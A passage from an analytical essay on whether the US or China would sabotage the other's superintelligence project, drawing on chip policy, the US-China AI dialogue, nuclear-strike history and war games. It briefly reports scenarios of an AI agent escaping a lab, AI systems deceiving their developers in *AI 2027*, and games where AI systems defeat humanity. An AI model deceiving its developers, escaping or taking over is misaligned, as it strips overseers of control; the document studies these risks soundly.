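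Some members of Congress take the opposite view. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might not be able to control a superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for a ban on building one. She is also worried about control, so a foreign government would learn little from her position about American plans for dominance.

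All the American officials who argue for speed give the same reason, that China might win. None of the remarks quoted here mention a possible Chinese attack on an American laboratory that got too far ahead. If Beijing has been trying to deter a superintelligence project, the public arguments for racing do not reflect it.

### Chips as a test of belief

The United States already openly uses coercion to slow Chinese AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' datacentres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule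 took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Like sabotage, these controls slow a rival's AI against its will, but they don't deter in the way MAIM does, because China can't avoid them by giving up its most dangerous research. They apply to the whole industry, including laboratories that aren't attempting an intelligence recursion. They also risk much less than an attack on a datacentre would, so a government could find them worthwhile even if it put the chance of a decisive advantage at only a few per cent. The controls are therefore little evidence of how alarmed Washington is.

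The United States makes an exception to its export controls by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Trump told Fox News in November that sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This policy makes sense if AI improves steadily and the United States can stay ahead by keeping the newest chips to itself, but it would be reckless if the H200s might help China gain a decisive advantage. Trump has also put off tougher limits, according to American media reports. When asked about divisions in his administration before the trip to Shenzhen, he said it would be unwise to "insult China just before you get there".

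But American policy reflects disputes between departments as well as a belief about AI. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. An official in Beijing therefore could not safely infer a single American view of AI from the rules.

China has not bought as many H200s as it could. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" while China tries to build its own chips, an area where he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China expected the next year or two to settle the balance of power, it would presumably take every good chip it could get. It seems to be accepting slower progress now to become independent later, which suggests that it expects the competition to last. But Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips abroad, which the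 November rule was written to stop, so low H200 orders don't prove that China has little demand for computing power.

Spending is harder to interpret, because companies do so much of it. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is a large investment for a company, but it would not strain the Chinese state's finances. A sudden government programme to concentrate the country's chips, electricity and scientists in one project would be much stronger evidence of alarm.

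China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the November rule, and China could again restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes China's response so far as restrained, because Xi hopes Trump will hold back the officials who want tighter controls. 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* that on 1 December a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI development through its rules on chips and remote computing.

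China is using its leverage to get more access to American computing power, as a competitor would. It has not demanded that the United States train smaller models or stop automating AI research. A government that saw the American projects as a mortal threat would also have reason to bargain over them.

Espionage is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that earlier in 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. A government that intends to keep up would have reason to steal technology, but so would an alarmed one looking for a project's weak points. Neither government has treated spying as a reason to break off relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the head of Nvidia,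 Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said that Trump and Xi did not discuss the allegations, according to udn's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

### The talks on AI

The Super Intelligence Dialogue came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Bessent said at the time that he wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese Commerce Ministry says that the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November.

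The White House did not say when the channel would open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

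Her distinction matters for sabotage. If malicious code damaged an American datacentre, Washington would want to know whether China had sent it or whether it came from an AI agent that had escaped from a laboratory. A working channel of communication between the two governments could stop an accident from starting a war, but a saboteur might also use it to blame an escaped agent.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also mentioned agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both countries face these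 dangers, which are easier to discuss than the danger each poses to the other. A government that feared subjugation would want to know how much AI research its rival had automated and whether it planned to automate the rest, but the agenda Bessent described includes neither question.

Both governments have placed the dialogue within their trade consultations, under officials responsible for the economy. This may also suggest that neither sees AI as a matter of national survival, though the governments may simply have chosen officials who already had a working relationship.

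After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI. VOA notes that this does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings limit what armed forces may let AI do, but they would not slow a project to make AI more capable.

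The next round was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it went ahead. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

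Even modest talks could change what the two governments believe about each other's AI. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about American AI in the same way. A sceptical government might become alarmed, or might conclude that the other side was further from superintelligence than its companies claimed.

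Chinese and American defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two militaries met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow because American officials disagree about it. These contacts suggest that both sides want to avoid an unintended war. They are weaker evidence about whether either side would attack deliberately, since a government planning limited sabotage would also want a way to keep the conflict limited.

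### Why nobody has openly threatened an AI project

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. A government might stay silent because it doubts the danger. It might see the danger and fear retaliation, or it might be making its threats and carrying out its sabotage in secret. The evidence from China fits these explanations to different degrees:

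| Evidence | Doubt | Fear of retaliation | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China presses for access to American chips | Fits well, since it expects to compete | Fits, since catching up is safer than attacking | Could be true either way |
| China orders few H200s | Fits, since it can afford to wait | Fits poorly, since it would need to catch up fast | Could be true either way |
| China rejects calls to slow down | Fits well | Fits poorly, unless the terms were the problem | Could be a pretence |
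| China threatens trade measures but not datacentres | Fits well | Fits well, since trade measures are unlikely to start a war | Fits if it makes the other threats in private |
| American leaders argue for speed without mentioning sabotage | Fits well | Fits well | Fits poorly if China has made private threats |

Doubt about a decisive advantage explains the most with the fewest extra assumptions, but it is harder to separate from fear of retaliation than the table suggests. A government may hold back because it thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely or because it thinks an attack would have severe consequences, and its silence looks the same in both cases. Its behaviour should differ when it can reduce the danger safely. A government that feared a rival's AGI but dared not attack would have every reason to ask for inspections, propose equal limits on training or rush to build up its own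 computing power. China's interest in talks about control is weak evidence of such fear, but its modest chip orders are evidence against it.

A secret threat can deter only if its target hears it. If Beijing had privately warned Washington that it would sabotage a recursion, Trump and Bessent would presumably know, yet they continue to urge American companies forward. They might not believe the warning, or they might be slowing a project out of public view. Either would explain why the threat has had no visible effect, but each requires an additional assumption.

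Sabotage is easier to hide than a private threat. A failed training run or a batch of faulty chips may look like bad luck, and a company that suspected an attack might not announce it, so public evidence can't rule out sabotage on this scale. But sabotage that its victim mistakes for bad luck doesn't deter anybody, because the victim doesn't learn that a foreign government wants the project to stop.

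China may also be waiting for a recursion to begin, a possibility MIRI raised in 2025. METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic came out only weeks ago, too recently to expect a new policy. If Chinese experts find the report convincing, the first signs would probably be changes in what Beijing asks for in the talks.

### Hidden and feigned alarm

A government that fears a rival's project has good reasons to hide its fear. An open threat would encourage the rival to protect its datacentres before an attack. If China made such a threat, American officials would also learn that it considers superintelligence decisive, which might make them want superintelligence more. Xi also has a trade truce to protect, which is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

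China's silence is therefore weak evidence that its leaders doubt American AI will become decisive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that they privately expect it to. If alarmed leaders would stay silent half the time and doubtful ones 95% of the time, China's silence should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. If alarmed leaders would instead stay silent 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 27%.

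Expressions of alarm can also be insincere, since both governments have reasons to make them whether or not they believe them. Warnings about loss of control help China present itself as a responsible leader in global AI governance, which it wants the United Nations to oversee. Trump's claim that the winner of the AI race wins everything is useful in arguments against domestic regulation.

Actions that conflict with a government's other goals are harder to fake. If China suddenly bought every chip the United States would license, despite its wish for independence, or offered to open its datacentres to inspectors in return for access to American ones, a sceptical observer would have to take that seriously. So far, China's chip purchases, trade demands and diplomacy all serve aims it would have even if it expected AI to progress gradually.

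American officials seem to take this conduct at face value. Colby says he thinks the Chinese understand that the Americans "are not trying to put their hands around our throats". If Chinese leaders are hiding their alarm, he is wrong, and an attack would surprise Washington.

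## Past decisions to attack or tolerate a rival's weapons programme

Governments rarely publish their debates about attacking another country, but historians can now read much of what American officials wrote in the early 1960s when they considered destroying China's nuclear weapons programme. The United States decided to tolerate the Chinese bomb. Israel later bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and both Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's programme. These cases give some idea of how much a government's decision to attack depends on its view of the danger, compared with the consequences it expects from attacking.

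### Kennedy's alarm over China

One of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to reconstruct what he tried to do about it. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. The government had not yet prepared a thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change.

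In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China. The options included diplomacy, propaganda, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, was a hawk, but he advised that overt force was "unrealistic". If the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and the conflict might grow. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

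Kennedy therefore looked for partners. In July he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, but doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba two years earlier. He had also mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

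Kennedy feared China's nuclear programme enough to have several agencies plan against it, but every scheme he favoured would have let the United States share or avoid the blame. In ten months of serious alarm, he had not ordered an attack without that protection, even though China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands. He was assassinated in November 1963, so nobody knows whether he would eventually have done so.

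American public statements made it hard to tell how worried officials were about China's nuclear programme. In August 1963 Kennedy spoke at a press conference of a "menacing situation". But in 1962 his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had approved an open and covert propaganda campaign to play down any Chinese test, in the hope that Asians would react by asking what had taken China so long. The campaign was still running in July 1964, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). American officials wanted to deny China prestige, so they had a reason to sound calm whatever they privately thought. It is similarly hard to interpret China's silence about American AI today.

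### The State Department's case for calm

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, studied what a Chinese bomb would do. By October 1963 he had a 100-page version of the study ready, and officials across the government broadly agreed with it. He concluded that for the indefinite future a Chinese bomb would not change "the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia.

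Robert Johnson's main reason was that American forces could reach China while Chinese forces could not reach the United States. A Chinese leader considering serious aggression would have to expect an American response that might destroy his small arsenal, so he was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under attack. Johnson thought the asymmetry would survive even if China acquired intercontinental missiles, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He did see political dangers, since China's neighbours might be frightened into accommodating it and Chinese leaders might overestimate their psychological advantage and probe a little more boldly. He thought the United States could deal with these dangers by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region.

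Robert Johnson accepted that China would get the bomb and expected it to cause trouble, but he did not think the trouble would be large enough to upset a balance that rested on American nuclear superiority. His position is close to that of a government that doubts a rival's AI will bring decisive advantage.

The study affected what officials thought they should do. Rusk liked it, and Robert Komer, on the White House staff, told Bundy that if the Chinese were going to remain cautious, there was "less incentive for us" to attack. Bundy was less impressed, and the following April he complained that a later paper along the same lines "defused the issue too much", because he expected the political consequences to be far greater.

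Robert Johnson then considered four methods of attack: an American air raid, a raid by Taiwan's air force, sabotage by agents already in China, and an airdrop of saboteurs from Taiwan. The American raid would take too many sorties, Taiwan's air force could not carry out a raid, and there were no agents in China to carry out sabotage. A team of 100 saboteurs might do great damage at one site, but several sites would need almost simultaneous attacks. A successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also saw benefits, mainly that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs, but he concluded that the threat did not justify "great political costs or high military risks".

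### The decision to let China test

By August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. CIA analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because they assumed the bomb would use plutonium and calculated that China did not have enough. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing suitable material since January. Robert Johnson had described that plant as "possibly incompleteable". The analysts had also mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, so even successful sabotage there could have left the enrichment plant running.

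On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their recommendation the same day. They left open the options of attacking the nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow again. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took the Chinese bomb for granted and said it had "no importance" against either the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

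The Diplomat's title gives Robert Johnson's study more credit than the documents support. Rusk sent the president a short summary of the study's conclusions in May 1964, but there is no proof that it changed the president's mind. President Johnson was also campaigning as a peace candidate, the Soviets had refused to help, and he was anxious to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think his wish to avoid a confrontation with China mattered most. The lower estimate of the threat and the dangers of an attack both favoured restraint, so the decision cannot show which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

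In September 1964 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was among the advisers who opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. Two months later he told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that it would be worth bombing the Chinese facilities if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. He was prepared to consider an attack once the United States might already be facing many of the consequences. President Johnson was not, and when he escalated the war in 1965 he avoided anything likely to bring China into it.

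None of this could have deterred China. In early September William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and justify building the bomb. Deterring a project can therefore conflict with destroying it, because a public threat gives up surprise. Threats might not have worked anyway. Mao Zedong had authorised the programme during a crisis with the United States over islands off Taiwan, and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan in 1958 strengthened his belief that the decision was right.

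### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had done nothing, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and there would have been "another Holocaust". Fuhrmann quotes him in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* to show how earlier wars between Iraq and Israel made the threat look existential. Israel readily tolerated Algeria's nuclear programme, although Algeria was also hostile, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

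The bombing of Osiraq came after several years of quieter measures. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, says Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979 that damaged the reactor cores intended for Iraq. They may also have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers. These measures resemble MAIM's escalation ladder, except that Iraq did not back down at any rung.

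Israel also had the highest estimate of how much plutonium the reactor could produce. Reiter cites annual estimates of 1 kg from the CIA, about 2 kg from the Iraqis, about 4 kg from the French and about 8 kg from the Israelis. Since even an advanced design needs about 5 kg, the Israeli figure implied more than one bomb a year and the American figure about one every five years. All these estimates depended on Iraq being able to evade inspection. Reiter thinks it probably could not have, because making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports.

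The risk of retaliation was lower than usual. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and had been at war with Iran since the previous September, and Iranian aircraft had already slightly damaged the same reactor. Libya hoped to retaliate by bombing Dimona, Israel's nuclear site, but according to Fuhrmann neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed that the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. She concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term danger.

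Historians disagree about Iraq's intentions before the raid. Reiter says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises Braut-Hegghammer's view that political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best" and the programme was drifting. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a dictator can give an order and then fail to fund it. Reiter agrees with her that Saddam committed more resources after the attack and hid the work. The concealment helped protect the programme in the 1991 Gulf War, when American bombers missed some nuclear facilities because their commanders did not know about them.

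### The Syrian reactor

Syria later built a reactor in secret at al Kibar, with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could have done so with "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were confident that the building contained a reactor, but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel carried out the strike itself that September, before the reactor started running.

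Olmert and Bush had much the same evidence about a building in Syria. Olmert, whose country borders Syria, attacked it, while Bush did not, even though he had the stronger air force. A Syrian bomb was less of a threat to the distant United States, and the invasion of Iraq had made Bush wary of attacking another Arab country over doubtful intelligence about weapons.

Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders criticised Israel. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to pretend it had lost nothing worth avenging. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt the reactor, so this attack seems to have delayed its target's programme longer than the others did. Syria depended on a foreign supplier and one vulnerable building, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

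### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It offered a way to slow Iran's programme without a war, and it may have helped the United States persuade Israel to put off an air raid. About 1,000 centrifuges broke or had to be replaced, which roughly matches the 11% figure in MIRI's analysis of MAIM. American officials privately estimated a delay of a year and a half to two years, which some outside experts thought far too high. Iran installed replacements, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks, perhaps in revenge.

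Stuxnet suited governments that were worried about Iran's nuclear programme but unwilling to go to war over it. However, it could not deter Iran while Iranian engineers blamed the centrifuge failures on faulty equipment.

Israel moved to open war on 13 June 2025, bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. Its government said Iran was close to a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though its stock of highly enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. President Trump dismissed their assessment, and on 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A power racing to build AGI could make a serious mistake by relying on the scepticism of its rival's intelligence service, because the rival's leader may not share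 it.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. An early American military assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far short of weapons grade. The first bombing did not end the dispute over the programme, and the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026.

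### What the larger record shows

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the attacks and forget most of the programmes that nobody attacked. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled data on every occasion from 1941 to 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They tested statistically whether the perceived threat explains these occasions better than the likely drawbacks of attacking do.

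Fuhrmann and Kreps found attacks or serious plans to attack more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policies. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation appeared to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences when they feel seriously threatened. In 2020 another team reran the analysis with their data and code and got the same result for past conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps classified every case correctly.

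This gives MAIM some support, because it suggests that an alarmed government will carry out its threat despite the risks. But the study covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the risk of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. It also counts serious plans, not only actual raids, as signs of willingness to attack. Kennedy's deliberations about China, which went on to build a bomb, therefore count alongside Begin's bombing, which destroyed Iraq's reactor.

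Fuhrmann's own later survey gives costs more weight. He says the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs, and India refrained from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation. The findings fit together if a sense of threat puts an attack on the agenda and the price then decides whether it happens. Several decisions follow that pattern:

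| Decision | How leaders saw the danger | Expected price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963 | Intolerable | War with China, perhaps a wider one | Planning and a search for partners |
| United States and China, 1964 | Serious but bearable | The same, just before an election | Tolerated the bomb |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Threat to national survival | Limited, with Iraq already at war | Bombed the reactor |
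| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Grave | War with Pakistan and condemnation | Approved a raid, then cancelled it |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Worth risking a war | A second Korean War | Negotiated a freeze |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Threat to national survival | Limited, if Israel kept quiet | Bombed the reactor |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Uncertain | Diplomatic damage | Declined to attack |

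In these cases, no government that thought the danger bearable or uncertain attacked in peacetime, and three that were very worried also held back. Alarm therefore seems nearly necessary for a peacetime attack but far from sufficient. In wartime, a government can have other reasons to attack. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, which did not require a belief that Iran was seeking a bomb.

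The three threat factors give a mixed forecast of attacks on AI projects. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and their foreign policies diverge, so two of the factors are present on both sides. The third, a non-democratic target, applies only when Washington considers attacking a Chinese project. Fuhrmann notes that every attack in this record meant to stop a country getting its first bomb was against a non-democracy, which he explains by the restraints that courts and legislatures place on democratic leaders. Officials in Beijing may doubt that American courts would restrain Washington.

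### Is Iran a good model for MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguished MAIM from nuclear retaliation by comparing it with American action against Iran. The comparison works for that purpose because the United States and Israel tried to stop a project before it produced a weapon, and used cyberattacks before bombs. The case also shows that governments will attack a programme whose purpose is disputed.

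The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a poor example of deterrence. American presidents had said for years that all options were on the table, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and the attacks happened because the threat had failed to stop the programme. They were also preventive rather than preemptive, since no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent.

Defenders of MAIM could answer that the threat of attack did influence Iran, which stopped at 60% enrichment and, on the American assessment, had not decided to build a weapon. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that threats can steer a state away from the most dangerous methods even if they don't end its project. But sanctions and Iran's domestic politics could also explain its restraint. A more serious problem for this defence is that Iran was attacked despite its restraint. A threat gives a government reason to stay below a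 limit only if it expects to be left alone there. A state racing to build AGI that concluded from Iran's case that restraint would not protect it would hide its work and speed it up.

The largest difference between these cases and an AI race is that Iran, like China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. LeMay worried about escalation even though China had no bomb, whereas today each side in an AI race could destroy the other's cities. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's threat to strike Chinese nuclear facilities during the border fighting of 1969, when China had a small arsenal. The Soviet leaders did not carry out the threat, and historians are unsure whether they meant to. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, although Israel was by then widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already at war with an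 American-led coalition that Israel had not joined. These cases show that governments have considered, and in Iraq's case attempted, attacks on a nuclear-armed state's most sensitive sites, but they give little reason to expect such an attack in peacetime from a government that doubts its rival's project would bring decisive advantage.

Nuclear programmes also have physical thresholds. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that bombs need, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure its enrichment, and a test explosion proves that a country has succeeded. AI research has no agreed measure of this kind. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because officials with clear nuclear thresholds still could not tell how close a rival was to them. The CIA looked for the wrong bomb material in China, and estimates of Osirak's output differed by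 a factor of eight. With an AI project, officials would also disagree about where the threshold lies.

American AI development would also be harder to cripple, because it is spread over many companies and datacentres and the trained models can be copied. Fuhrmann argues that Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria partly because each programme had one essential building and neither country was about to produce a bomb. Before the strikes on Iran, he warned that success was less likely there because the programme had several sites.

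In one respect, though, governments may be more tempted to sabotage a rival's AI project than the nuclear cases suggest. The United States in 1964 and Israel in 1981 already had the bomb, or were widely believed to have it, so delaying a rival by a few years only postponed a problem. A country that is a few months behind in AI could use a delay of that length to catch up. A modest setback like the one Stuxnet caused might then matter much more to a government that believed the lead was about to become decisive than to one that expected the race to go on for decades.

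## War games, scenarios and expert estimates

No government has had to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. Researchers have studied the decision through war games, scenarios and estimates of how likely each step is. Most of the people involved already take superintelligence seriously, so their work is a better guide to how an alarmed government would act than to how a doubtful one would.

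### Sabotage in tabletop games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI, in which some players govern the United States or China and others run companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version, which had been run 30 times by then. The designers wanted to explore plausible futures, teach people about AI strategy and encourage "shared visions for beneficial AI". Such a game can show players choices they had not considered, but it is a poor way to measure how often governments would make those choices. Players also expect AI to transform the game's world before the game ends, even if the ministers they are playing would not.

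The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, runs games that can last more than six hours. They draw on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Players act as governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. One game began about nine months before superintelligence. Because the organisers had settled the speed of takeoff in advance, a Chinese team that expected decades of gradual progress would have been wrong.

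In MIRI's analysis of MAIM, Abecassis reports that the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects in the AI Futures games and in a game he calls Superintelligence Rising (apparently Intelligence Rising). Both sides slowed somewhat but continued. He had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, though he admits that his sample was small.

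If players who knew that superintelligence was coming kept racing under sabotage, then a threat from a rival who doubts that it is coming should restrain them even less. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that slowing a race is still useful. But if sabotage slows both sides about equally, the government that is behind stays behind and has as much to fear as before.

Abecassis observed that players often turned to sabotage and that it failed. The first observation is better evidence than the second, because the players chose to attack but a facilitator decided what each attack achieved. One participant in an AI Futures game complained that the game master had to make such decisions quickly and ad hoc. If facilitators believe that AI projects recover easily, sabotage will fail in game after game, even if it would work against a real datacentre. The players' choices are imperfect evidence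 too, since players face no real retaliation.

In one AI Futures game, "Optimal China", China's leaders were competent, had no doubts, and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The AI systems won easily. In a companion game, the alarmed and competent government was American, and the humans won because it secured a pause. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American government that wanted to keep going. The humans in "Optimal China" lost even though missiles destroyed datacentres holding much of the world's computing power. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though the late start gave it little time.

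A single game is weak evidence, but in this one the deterrent failed even though China was fully convinced of the danger. China also needed a way to pressure Washington.

### A fictional China that wakes up

In *AI 2027*, China realises in 2026 that it is falling behind, largely because it lacks computing power. It sends all the new AI chips it can make or smuggle to one enormous datacentre, which ends up with a tenth of the world's AI computing power, about as much as a single leading American laboratory. Knowt's study notes on *AI 2027* add that the government nationalises AI research, pools half of the country's computing power and debates whether to steal the best American model now or wait for a better one and risk the Americans improving their security first.

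In a fictional scenario set in 2027, an American company called OpenBrain automates its coding and speeds up its research, and China steals its model. The US government discovers the theft and becomes more involved with the company. China is still a few months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down because its AI may be deceiving it.

Even this alarmed China first tries to catch up, and considers harsher measures only if that fails. *AI 2027* predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender", because the countries that are behind will see the leader gaining a decisive advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if China were about to reach superintelligence three months after the United States, it might consider striking American datacentres, or the two countries might agree on a joint project. But this depends on everybody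 seeing the situation ahead of time, and a power that doubts the leader will gain a decisive advantage does not see it.

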